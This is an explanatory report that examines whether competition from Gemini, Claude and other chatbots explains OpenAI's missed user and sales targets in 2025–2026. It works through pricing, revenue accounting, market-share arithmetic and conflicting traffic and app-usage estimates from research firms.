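# Competition from Rival Chatbots and OpenAI's Missed Targets in 2026

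## How OpenAI earns money and how its targets are counted

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, the most widely used AI chatbot. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had missed its own goals for new users and sales, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Rival chatbots were growing fast in the same months, which raises the question of whether their growth caused the shortfall.

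Most of the argument concerns Gemini and Claude. Google makes Gemini and can offer it to people who already use its search engine, Android phones and office software. Claude comes from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, and has done best with programmers and businesses. Among the other rivals, Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which is part of the social network X. Microsoft's Copilot works inside Windows and Office and runs partly on OpenAI's own models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a free chatbot and lets anyone download the models behind it. Perplexity answers questions by searching the web and linking to what it finds. Meta offers its assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook.

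### What OpenAI sells

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. In a funding announcement of 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and more than 50 million subscribers, or roughly one user in eighteen. By November, about 100 million customers were paying, 8.5 percent of weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), though the two counts may not treat business accounts the same way. OpenAI can therefore miss a user target by tens of millions and lose little money if the missing people would have used the free version.

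The company charges everyone else in several ways. CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing* (2026) listed the subscription prices below on 10 October 2026.

| Product | Who pays | Charge in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT | Advertisers | Nothing to the user |
| Go | Individuals and advertisers | $8 a month |
| Plus | Individuals | $20 a month |
| Pro | Heavy individual users | $100, $200 or $500 a month |
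| Business | Companies | $25 per user a month, or $20 with annual billing; premium seats cost more |
| Enterprise | Large organizations | By negotiation |
| API | Software developers and companies | By the amount of text the models process |

Go is the newest of the consumer plans. OpenAI launched it in India in August 2025 and made it available worldwide on 16 January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). Someone who moves down from Plus to Go still counts as a subscriber but pays 60 percent less, so the number of subscribers can rise while subscription revenue stays flat.

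Business customers buy seats, which are accounts for their employees. In November 2025 OpenAI had more than one million paying business customers and about seven million seats, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI achieves record growth, but no IPO in sight*. OpenAI said in its March announcement that enterprise made up more than 40 percent of revenue, and it expected enterprise to match consumer revenue by the end of 2026. But The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, citing the news site The Information, describes internal documents that put business revenue at only $2 billion for 2025, less than a sixth of the total. Those documents forecast API revenue separately, so the 40 percent figure probably includes it.

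OpenAI's API lets other companies' software use its models. Customers pay per token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. In March 2026, OpenAI's models were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute through the API. OpenAI can lose this income faster than subscription income, because a developer can send the next request to Claude or Gemini instead.

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which writes, runs and corrects software by itself. It had more than 2 million weekly users by the end of March, five times as many as three months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Pricing* page, every ChatGPT plan includes some Codex use, and companies can also choose a version with no fixed fee and pay by use. Part of Codex's revenue is therefore counted as subscription revenue, where outsiders cannot separate it from revenue from ordinary chat.

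OpenAI began showing ads in 2026, on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go. The first trial passed $100 million in annualized revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a year) in under six weeks. That was less than half a percent of the company's total revenue at the time, too little to make up for a weak quarter. By December, annualized ad revenue was $3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried.

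Competition can also cost OpenAI money without taking away customers. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reported in November 2026 that the company had cut the prices of its latest models to win a larger share of the business market. A count of users or seats would not show that loss.

### What the measures count

An active user is someone who uses a product at least once in a given day, week or month. OpenAI missed its goal of one billion *weekly* users by the end of 2025. According to *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026), ChatGPT reached one billion *monthly* users in June 2026. A person who opens ChatGPT once in June is included in the monthly count but in only one of that month's weekly counts, so the June figure does not show that OpenAI had reached its weekly goal six months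 late.

These figures are also not exact counts of people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI identifies logged-in users by email address and everyone else by browser cookie, a small file that a website leaves on a device. OpenAI therefore counts a person twice if they have two addresses, or if they use ChatGPT without logging in on a phone and a laptop in the same week. The authors, several of them OpenAI employees, expect the total to be somewhat higher than the true number of people.

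Outside firms cannot see those accounts, so they use data on web visits, app use and payments instead. Share of web visits is one assistant's visits as a percentage of all visits to a chosen list of AI websites. It leaves out apps, business contracts and revenue. Share of app users is one app's daily users as a percentage of the sum of daily users across a chosen list of chatbot apps. Research firms estimate payments from panel data, which cover a sample of people whose card payments, emailed receipts or device use the firms can see. Household card data can include a $20 subscription but will generally miss a subscription that an employer pays for.

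Churn is the percentage of users or subscribers who stop using or paying for a service in a given period, and retention is the percentage who stay. For example, if a service with 50 million subscribers had a churn rate of 5 percent a month, it would lose 2.5 million of them every month and have to replace them before it could grow. Those who left may have moved to Claude or decided that the free version was good enough, and the churn rate alone does not show which.

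Annualized revenue, which companies also call run-rate revenue, causes the most confusion. It is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. In December 2026, the Journal article in the Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI adds the revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent product usage. Earlier in the year, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* had described a simpler method for OpenAI, four weeks of revenue multiplied by thirteen, and had said that Anthropic was the one that counted subscriptions separately. Either OpenAI changed its formula during 2026 or the earlier account left out a step.

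OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer spends $100 on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, OpenAI counts only its 20 percent cut, $20. When a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full $100 and records the provider's share as an expense. The Decoder notes that both practices follow American accounting rules, but that Anthropic's revenue probably looks larger than it would under OpenAI's method.

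In autumn 2026, some professional investors put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion when it was about $50 billion, because they had applied Anthropic's way of counting to OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. They started from $40 billion and added the 70 percent growth that OpenAI had told them about, but 70 percent growth to $50 billion implies a starting figure of about $29 billion. Comparisons of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue at any date could contain a similar error.

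### Market share and numbers of users

Much of the evidence about rivals comes as shares, while OpenAI's user goal was a number. A simple identity connects the two:

users = size of the market × share of the market

Suppose chatbots have 1 billion users in total and ChatGPT has 80 percent of them, or 800 million. A year later, the total is 1.5 billion and ChatGPT's share is 60 percent, or 900 million. ChatGPT has gained 100 million users even though its share fell by a quarter. Because the market grew by half, ChatGPT would have lost users only if its share had dropped below about 53 percent.

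If this imaginary ChatGPT had a target of 1,000 million users, it would have missed by 100 million. It would have reached the target with a 67 percent share of the same market, which suggests that rivals caused the miss. It would also have reached the target with its 60 percent share if the market had been 1,667 million, which suggests that slow market growth was the cause. The identity is equally consistent with both explanations. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the rivals' new users would otherwise have used ChatGPT or no chatbot at all.

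*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of models on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models from many companies. It covered January to April 2025, around the release of three new models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, but use of the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta models in the comparison did not clearly change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and then Gemini 2.5 Pro, use did not clearly fall for any of the comparison models. Fradkin concludes that the Google models mostly enlarged the market.

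That is a reason not to treat every gain for Gemini as a loss for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence about 2026. OpenRouter has no data on the ChatGPT app, and its traffic leans heavily toward programming and role-play. The marketplace also grew about fivefold over those three months, so a model whose use only held steady may have missed many customers it would otherwise have won.

The same study found a good deal of multi-homing, which means using or paying for several assistants at the same time. Two coding apps and two chat apps each used models from different companies. This is only indirect evidence of how individuals behave, because each person using an app could still stick to one model. Multi-homing lowers an assistant's share even when none of its users leave. If 100 people all use ChatGPT and 25 of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share of summed users falls from 100 to 80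 percent, although it still has 100 users. Whether it loses revenue depends on whether those 25 keep paying for it.

### Where OpenAI stood at the start of 2026

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, by the technology writer Ed Zitron, who saw audited accounts that the Financial Times also checked. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), gives annualized revenue of $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. The two sets of figures are roughly consistent. If annualized revenue rose in a straight line from $6 billion at the start of 2025 to $20 billion at the end, it averaged $13 billion over the year, close to the revenue in the audited accounts.

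For 2026 the reported target was about $30 billion, again in actual revenue over the calendar year. To reach it, OpenAI had to multiply its sales by 2.3, compared with 3.5 in 2025, but the increase in dollars was larger, at $17 billion compared with $9 billion. At the end of March OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month. Had it earned that much in each of the first three months, it would have needed an average of about $2.7 billion a month for the rest of the year. The Journal reported that OpenAI had missed monthly sales goals. Because OpenAI had planned for sales to keep climbing, a poor start made the annual target harder to reach, but still possible.

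OpenAI can miss a user goal and still meet a revenue goal. In 2025, it missed its goal for weekly users but, The Decoder reported, beat its own revenue forecast by $100 million. Deals it signed that year committed it to roughly $600 billion of future data-center spending, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*, so any lasting revenue shortfall would raise the question of how it could pay.

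## Late 2025: ChatGPT's growth slows as Gemini grows

GZERO Media reported that OpenAI hoped to grow ChatGPT from 250 million users to a billion in about a year. The Journal later reported an internal goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*.

For much of that year the goal looked within reach. OpenAI had 400 million weekly users in February 2025, and Willison quoted 500 million for late March in *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth*. Fortune (2025) linked the spring surge to ChatGPT's new image generator, which people used to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki. WERSM reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced 800 million in October. OpenAI took almost five months to add the next hundred million, announcing more than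 900 million on 27 February 2026.

### How far short OpenAI fell

The table shows average growth between OpenAI's announcements, treating each round figure as exact.

| Period | Weekly users | Average gain per month | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March to early October 2025 | 500 to 800 million | 48 million | 7.9% |
| Early October 2025 to late February 2026 | 800 to 900 million | 21 million | 2.5% |
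| Late February to early August 2026 | 900 million to 1 billion | 19 million | 2.0% |

OpenAI usually reports its user counts as "more than" a round number, so the true gains could differ. If each figure was up to 50 million too low, ChatGPT gained 11 to 32 million users a month from October to February, compared with 40 to 56 million a month before that, so rounding alone would not explain the slowdown.

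OpenAI gave no figure for 31 December. If ChatGPT grew evenly between October and February, it ended 2025 with about 860 million weekly users, 140 million (14 percent) short of the goal.

ChatGPT would probably have missed the goal even if its growth hadn't slowed. At 48 million new users a month, it would have reached about 935 million by the end of December. Continuing to grow 7.9 percent a month, which means adding more people each month than the month before, would have brought it close to the goal, at about 990 million. The slowdown therefore accounts for roughly 75 million of the missing users, and the other 65 million are missing because the goal required growth to speed up. Rivals could be responsible for more than the 75 million only if they also prevented that acceleration.

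OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 27 April 2026 that nearly a billion people a week were using ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, according to Telecom Live's *Nearly a billion people now use ChatGPT and Codex weekly*. Three months later, The Information reported from internal company figures that ChatGPT alone was about to reach one billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI's target date. On 31 July OpenAI announced more than a billion active users, but CTV News noted that this covered all its products, and TechSpot noted that OpenAI had not said whether the count was weekly or monthly.

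OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, published on 6 August 2026, clearly stated that "Every week, 1 billion people turn to ChatGPT". Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* called this the first formal confirmation that ChatGPT alone had 1 billion weekly users.

### Google's new models and its distribution

Google uses the name Gemini both for its chatbot and for the models behind it. At the end of August 2025 it released an image generator nicknamed Nano Banana, which drew users to Gemini much as the Miyazaki pictures had drawn them to ChatGPT. Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. PPC Land, a marketing news site, connects the increase with the image generator.

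In mid-November Google followed with Gemini 3, which did well on standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Google put the model into many of its products on the day of release, and into its search engine faster than any earlier model. An improved image generator, Nano Banana Pro, also went viral.

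Google could reach people who had never decided to try a new chatbot. ChatGPT's users have to open its website or app, whereas Google has built Gemini into Search, Gmail, its Workspace office software and Android phones, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s traffic share hits lowest point since 2023 as Gemini surges* points out. Google can also sell AI to businesses in a bundle with Gmail and Docs. *The Tech Sector Is Closing In On OpenAI Which Has Some Disadvantages* (JL, 2025) reproduces a New York Times report that describes this as a disadvantage for OpenAI, which has no comparable office software.

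Google had both distribution and new models that people talked about, and distribution alone is unlikely to explain Gemini's growth. Microsoft put Copilot into Windows and Office, yet Copilot's small share of visits to AI websites shrank. Web visits leave out much of Copilot's use inside Office, but they also leave out Gemini's use inside Gmail, so the comparison is still useful.

Google's user counts for Gemini are monthly. The July 2026 figure in the table comes from PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, and the August figure comes from Google, as reported in TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*.

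| Date | Gemini's monthly users |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 450 million |
| October 2025 | 650 million |
| Early February 2026 | More than 750 million |
| July 2026 | 950 million |
| August 2026 | 1 billion |

Gemini's 750 million users are a monthly count, while ChatGPT's 800 or 900 million are weekly, so comparing them doesn't show that Gemini had almost caught up. ChatGPT's monthly total must have been higher than its weekly one. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) cites an estimate of 810 million monthly ChatGPT users in late 2025, which is probably too low because OpenAI was already reporting more than 800 million a week.

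*The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), by the research organization Epoch AI, offers fairer comparisons of ChatGPT and Gemini. In an Epoch AI poll, about 35 percent of registered American voters said they had used ChatGPT in the past week, and 24 percent said they had used Gemini. But Gemini was growing faster, with monthly users up about 30 percent between August and November, compared with 5 percent for ChatGPT. Gemini's users spent about 11 minutes a day in its app in November, more than twice as long as in March. ChatGPT's users spent 17 minutes a day in its app, up only 6 percent.

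Some of Google's gains may not appear in any of these counts. Google Search has an "AI Mode" that answers questions with Gemini 3, and someone who uses it instead of ChatGPT may never open the Gemini app.

### The "code red" memo

On 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to employees. OpenAI ranks internal emergencies as yellow, orange or red, and had already declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

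The Information quoted Altman as writing in the memo, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing its own source, reported that he called for a "surge" of work on the product. Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster and more reliable, to refuse fewer questions and to adapt better to each user. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) also listed image generation, the feature that had just helped Gemini.

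To free up staff, Altman postponed work on advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Nolan puts the length of the push at eight weeks.

Altman was most worried about Google. In an earlier memo, he had warned of "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds" because of Google's resurgence. In the code red memo, he promised a new reasoning model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later that month.

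The memo is good evidence that OpenAI's management took Google seriously, but weaker evidence that Google had already taken users from ChatGPT. Altman often sends such messages, according to the Times report. He sent a similar one in January 2025, after DeepSeek's chatbot became a sensation, and ChatGPT's weekly users then doubled within months. Most of the fixes he asked for also addressed faults in ChatGPT itself. Users had complained since August that GPT-5, the model behind it, was colder and too cautious. The Information later cited both that backlash and stronger competition as reasons for ChatGPT's slow growth that autumn.

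Because of the code red, OpenAI put off introducing ads, a new source of income. The delay probably cost it little, since the ads earned very little when they started in February 2026.

### The fall in visits over the holidays

A few weeks after the memo, ChatGPT's web traffic dropped. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT traffic falls as Google’s Gemini gains ground, data shows* (2026) gives estimates from Similarweb, which measures website traffic. ChatGPT's daily visits, averaged over a week, fell 22 percent, from about 203 million in early December to about 158 million in early January. Gemini's stayed between 55 and 60 million.

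The same article says Gemini was "cannibalising" nearly 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic by the end of December. That cannot be literally true, because 40 percent of ChatGPT's 158 million visits is 63 million, more than Gemini's total. The figure may instead be Gemini's traffic as a percentage of ChatGPT's.

In a post quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data*, Similarweb blamed the winter break for a fall in daily visits to all AI tools, which had returned to the level of August and September. Many people use chatbots for school or work, and Similarweb's *ChatGPT Starts to Bounce Back in US as School Year Resumes* had discussed school holidays as a possible reason for a dip in the summer of 2023.

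The combined decline in visits to ChatGPT and Gemini, about 17 percent, gives a rough estimate of the holiday's effect. At that rate, ChatGPT would have lost about 35 million daily visits, but it lost 45 million. By this estimate, the general decline explains more than three quarters of ChatGPT's drop, and its losses relative to Gemini explain the rest. However, ChatGPT had most of the combined visits, so a problem specific to ChatGPT would look like a general decline.

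January's traffic supports the holiday explanation more directly. PPC Land reports that by the middle of the month, AI traffic had peaked above the level of every month since August. If people had abandoned chatbots in December, they would not have returned so quickly.

ChatGPT's monthly visits had peaked in October, at about 6 billion according to Aigazine, and were already falling in November, before the break. Nolan reports that they rose again in January but stayed below the October peak, while Gemini passed 2 billion monthly visits for the first time. This smaller, longer decline is harder to attribute to the season.

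OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users rose by about 100 million between October and February, while web visits were falling or only recovering, so the weaker web traffic does not mean that ChatGPT was losing users. Epoch AI had noticed a similar gap over the previous year, when ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5-fold and its weekly users roughly tripled. It suggested that people were moving from the website to the app.

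### Whether Gemini's growth slowed ChatGPT's

ChatGPT's slowdown seems to have started before Gemini 3 came out in mid-November. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT's web traffic was flat from September, and monthly visits peaked in October. Nano Banana is a more likely cause than Gemini 3 because it came out just before the traffic flattened.

OpenAI, however, reported that ChatGPT grew from 700 million weekly users in August to 800 million in October, a gain of about 50 million a month and no slower than in the spring. Gemini added 200 million monthly users in roughly the same period, so both products were growing quickly. The outside estimate of 5 percent growth for ChatGPT between August and November is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures, which show about 14 percent by October. Either the estimate missed many users or ChatGPT's monthly and weekly users were growing at very different rates.

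Gemini's growth then slowed too. It gained 200 million monthly users between the July and October announcements, but about 100 million by the next one, even though Gemini 3 came out in between. If large numbers of people had been leaving ChatGPT for Gemini, Gemini's gains should have grown, not halved, as ChatGPT's shrank. Switching could still have had a delayed effect, since someone who tried Gemini in September might have used both for a while and not stopped opening ChatGPT every week until December.

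Gemini could also have slowed ChatGPT's growth without taking any of its existing users, if people new to chatbots tried Gemini first. Total user counts are not enough to tell whether this happened.

ChatGPT's growth may instead have slowed because of its size. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) notes that growth is much harder to sustain at a billion users than at a hundred million. That would explain a lower percentage growth rate better than it explains why the number of people joining each month fell by more than half. ChatGPT also hadn't reached a ceiling. By 2 November 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), about 200 million more than two months earlier. Gemini had by then passed a billion monthly users.

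## January to March 2026: which assistants gained users

OpenAI and Google announce user counts only every few months, and in round numbers, so commentators tracking the competition month by month in early 2026 relied mostly on two research firms. Similarweb estimates each assistant's share of web visits worldwide, and Apptopia estimates each app's share of daily app users in the United States. ChatGPT's share fell in both sets of estimates.

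The table's January web figures are for the 16th and come from PPC Land. The February web figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*, and the March ones from its *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth*. Apptopia publishes its app figures in *Gen AI Chatbots*, a monthly brief that covers the previous month. Blacker (2026) covers January, and later issues (Apptopia, 2026) cover February and March.

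| Measure and date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits, worldwide, 16 January | 64.6% | 22.0% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| Web visits, worldwide, February | 61.7% | 24.4% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Web visits, worldwide, March | 56.7% | 25.5% | Below 6.0% | 6.0% |
| App users, US, January | 45.3% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| App users, US, February | 42% | 25% | 15.3% | About 4% |
| App users, US, March | 38.7% | About 25% | 13.5% | 10% |

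Gemini was in second place throughout. It kept gaining web visits, but its share of American app users had settled at about 25 percent by January, up from about 13 percent in August 2025, according to Apptopia's March brief.

Claude gained the most during the quarter. In March its daily app users rose 167 percent and people downloaded the app 7.4 million times, nearly three times as many as in February. Many of the new users came after a public dispute over military contracts, and Anthropic was also advertising heavily.

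Grok and Microsoft's Copilot had much larger shares of app users than of web visits. Copilot had about 10 percent of American app users all quarter but only 1.1 percent of web visits. Part of Grok's gap comes from geography. The social network X has many American users, and in February Grok had 15 percent of app users in the United States but about 6 percent worldwide.

Perplexity's share of American app users peaked at about 6 percent in October 2025, fell below 2 percent in February and was 2.1 percent in March. DeepSeek's share was about 1 percent in March, when it had 114,000 daily users, down from 179,000 in September. DeepSeek was still important outside the United States. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek together accounted for nearly 90 percent of the time spent worldwide in AI assistant apps in the first quarter, according to Sensor Tower (2026), a research firm that competes with Apptopia.

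### How the firms make their estimates

Similarweb uses machine-learning models to estimate traffic from several kinds of data. According to its description of its methods, millions of websites and apps share their visitor statistics with it. It also collects anonymous data from consumer products on people's devices, gets data from partners such as internet providers, and automatically gathers public information from websites.

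Similarweb counts visits, so one student who opens ChatGPT five times in a day can add as much as five people who each open it once. Similarweb says it tracks individual web addresses, leaves out browser extensions, and sometimes counts two visits when one page forwards a visitor to another. The web figures also leave out people who have moved to the phone apps.

The Decoder attributes part of Gemini's growth to Google's Android notifications, which turn search queries into Gemini chats. Website visits prompted this way are weaker evidence than unprompted ones that someone chose Gemini over ChatGPT.

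Apptopia has changed its method. On an older page, *Our Data*, the firm said it estimated downloads and use from app store rankings, with the help of analytics shared by more than 125,000 apps, and did not rely on panel data. On its page *THE BEST DATA FOR INVESTORS*, it now advertises a panel of 3 to 4 million devices alongside the shared analytics. It estimates daily users with models and uses the device data for churn and for the overlap between apps.

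According to its help page, Apptopia tests its download and revenue models every month on real data that it held back when building them. It also advertises a median correlation of 0.94 between its estimates and the numbers companies report. That is evidence that the estimates follow trends, but not that their levels are accurate, because estimates that were always half the true number would have a correlation of 1.

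The DeepSeek figure suggests that Apptopia's user numbers may be wrong. If DeepSeek's 114,000 daily users were 1 percent of the market, all seven apps together had about 11 million, and ChatGPT had about 4.4 million. Even if DeepSeek's true share was only half a percent, ChatGPT would have had fewer than 9 million daily app users in the United States. But in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44 percent of American adults, well over 100 million people, said in February that they used ChatGPT. Some of them use it rarely or only on the web, but 9 million daily app users still seems far too few. Apptopia's shares and growth rates are therefore safer to use than its user numbers.

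The shares also depend on which apps Apptopia counts. Its seven are ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Copilot, Claude, Perplexity and DeepSeek. Adding Meta's assistant, which 14 percent of adults in Pew's survey used, compared with 8 percent for Grok, would lower every other share. The Copilot figure covers only the consumer app, not the version businesses use in Microsoft's office software. Apptopia notes that Gemini reaches Android users who never download a separate app.

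### Conflicts between the published figures

The web data seem to give three different accounts of how far ChatGPT fell in a year.

| Share of web visits | A year earlier | In 2026 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 86.6% | 64.6% | −22.0 |
| February | 75.7% | 61.7% | −14.0 |
| March | 77.4% | 56.7% | −20.7 |

ChatGPT's share had just dropped another three points, but comparing the January and February reports could make it look like ChatGPT was recovering, because their early 2025 baselines differ by 11 points. DeepSeek's chatbot surged in popularity around then and had 8.5 percent of visits in February 2025, according to Aigazine. If it had almost none when Similarweb took its January 2025 figure, its growth explains most of that gap.

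ChatGPT's share was 78.3 percent in June 2025, higher than in February, and still 74 percent in August. It then fell by more than 12 points in the six months to February 2026, so nearly all of the decline since February 2025 came after Google released Nano Banana at the end of August.

The reports also differ on how fast Claude grew. The Decoder says its share of web visits nearly tripled in a month, from 2.2 to 6.0 percent. But Similarweb's figure for February was 3.3 percent, which would mean the share rose by a little over 80 percent from February to March. The 2.2 percent is closer to the January figure, so the near-tripling probably took longer than a month.

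Apptopia's briefs contain a bigger conflict. The January brief, by Blacker, puts ChatGPT's share of app users at about 35 percent in the United States and close to 50 percent worldwide. The next brief gives 45.3 percent for the United States in January, and the one after that gives 57 percent worldwide in February. The American figures imply that ChatGPT gained about ten points in a month, but according to the April brief, its American share fell in March for the fourth month in a row.

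The later briefs are consistent with one another on the main shares, so it seems reasonable to use them and set the January one aside. For example, if Claude started at 4 percent and its users grew 167 percent while the whole market grew 5 percent, its new share would be 4 × 2.67 / 1.05, or about 10 percent, which is what Apptopia reported. Apptopia's May brief also repeats the 45.3 percent for January. A different list of apps or a change in the models could explain why the January brief differs.

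### Whether ChatGPT was losing users

According to Blacker's February brief, the chatbot app market grew 152 percent between January 2025 and January 2026, while ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent. Together, these figures imply that ChatGPT still grew by about 65 percent.

| App | January 2025 | January 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 69.1 | 0.453 × 252 = 114.2 | 45.1 |
| Gemini | 14.7 | 0.252 × 252 = 63.5 | 48.8 |
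| Grok | 1.6 | 0.152 × 252 = 38.3 | 36.7 |

ChatGPT had about 65 percent more daily users than a year earlier (114.2 / 69.1 = 1.65). It added nearly as many daily users as Gemini, even though its share fell by 24 percentage points and Gemini's rose by more than 10.

The calculation assumes that the 152 percent refers to the same American daily users as the shares. Kantrowitz (2026), who first reported the figures in *New Data*, says that the shares are American but does not say whether the market's growth is too. Even so, ChatGPT would have lost users only if the American market had grown by less than about 53 percent.

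The web data for the same year look similar. Kantrowitz cites Similarweb estimates that monthly visits to ChatGPT rose by 1.9 billion, from 3.8 billion to 5.7 billion, and visits to Gemini rose by about 1.7 billion, from 268 million to 2 billion.

A yearly comparison can also hide a recent decline. In its March brief, Apptopia reported that ChatGPT's daily app users had fallen for four months in a row in the United States and for three months worldwide. ChatGPT could still have grown 65 percent over the year if it grew quickly until the autumn and then slipped. According to Apptopia's later figures, the American market grew 22 percent between September and March, while ChatGPT's share fell from almost 52 to 38.7 percent. This implies that its daily users there fell by about 9 percent (0.387 × 1.22 / 0.52 = 0.91).

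Other sources for roughly the same months disagree about the direction.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Change for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apptopia | Daily app users, US | September to March | About −9% (calculated) |
| Apptopia | Daily app users, US | February to March | About −3% (calculated) |
| Similarweb | Web visits per day, worldwide | January to February | About +4% (calculated) |
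| Similarweb | Monthly app users, worldwide | January to February | +1.8% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users, worldwide | October to February | About +100 million |

ChatGPT's average daily web visits rose from about 184 million in January to 191 million in February, although its monthly total fell from 5.7 to 5.35 billion because February is shorter. Some of the daily increase came from the end of the holiday dip, which had lowered January's average. Gemini's daily visits grew faster, by about 17 percent, so ChatGPT lost share despite its growth.

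Aigazine, citing Similarweb data, reports that ChatGPT's monthly app users grew 1.8 percent. In the same data, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity lost monthly app users in February, and Claude gained 43 percent. Apptopia's finding that ChatGPT's daily users fell worldwide could still be right, since an app can reach more people in a month while people open it on fewer days. OpenAI's weekly count could rise while daily use falls for the same reason.

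ChatGPT's daily app users in the United States fell 13 percent from the day before on Saturday 28 February, when OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, and another 5 percent on Sunday, according to Sensor Tower data in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). But they were only 2 percent lower than the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose 3 percent on the Monday. Much of the weekend drop may have been ordinary rather than a response to the scandal, since many people use chatbots for work and so use them less on weekends.

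Sensor Tower also estimates how many unique users each assistant has across apps and the web combined. By that measure, ChatGPT's worldwide share fell below 50 percent for the first time in March 2026, though its app kept growing and reached a billion monthly users in May. Muppidi reports in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that Sensor Tower tracks 5 million consumers.

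Sensor Tower's estimates of user totals are also uncertain. Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market* reports a Sensor Tower estimate of 662 million monthly Gemini users in May, although Google had announced more than 750 million in February. Google may count uses of Gemini that Sensor Tower misses. If so, ChatGPT's true share was probably lower than Sensor Tower's estimate.

ChatGPT probably had fewer daily app users in the United States in March than in September, though the evidence comes mainly from Apptopia. A worldwide loss is much less likely, because OpenAI's own count rose, and that count is better evidence than a sample of phones. Growth in other countries could easily have made up for a 9 percent decline in the United States.

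The ranking of ChatGPT first and Gemini second is more certain. Gemini was about 40 percent of ChatGPT's size in February by web visits, 55 percent in Pew's survey and 60 percent by American app users. Its position did not depend only on Android. About 81 percent of its users had Android phones, compared with 70 percent of ChatGPT's, but it was also the second most downloaded AI assistant between January and May on iPhones and iPads, where Google cannot preinstall it.

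Below them, the order depends on the measure. In Pew's survey, twice as many adults used Copilot as Grok, but Grok is well ahead in Apptopia's data. Pew asked whether people ever use each chatbot, while Apptopia counts daily use, so Copilot may have many occasional users.

Claude's surge in March is also well supported, though its size is uncertain. PPC Land cites the measurement firm Comscore, which found growth of 130 percent from February to March, compared with Apptopia's 167 percent. Surveys found a smaller increase. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults three times in March and April whether they had used Claude in the past week, and 3.0, 4.4 and 4.3 percent said yes. Claude was the only assistant with a statistically significant rise, and it was barely significant (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test). The surveys may have started too late to capture the start of the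 surge.

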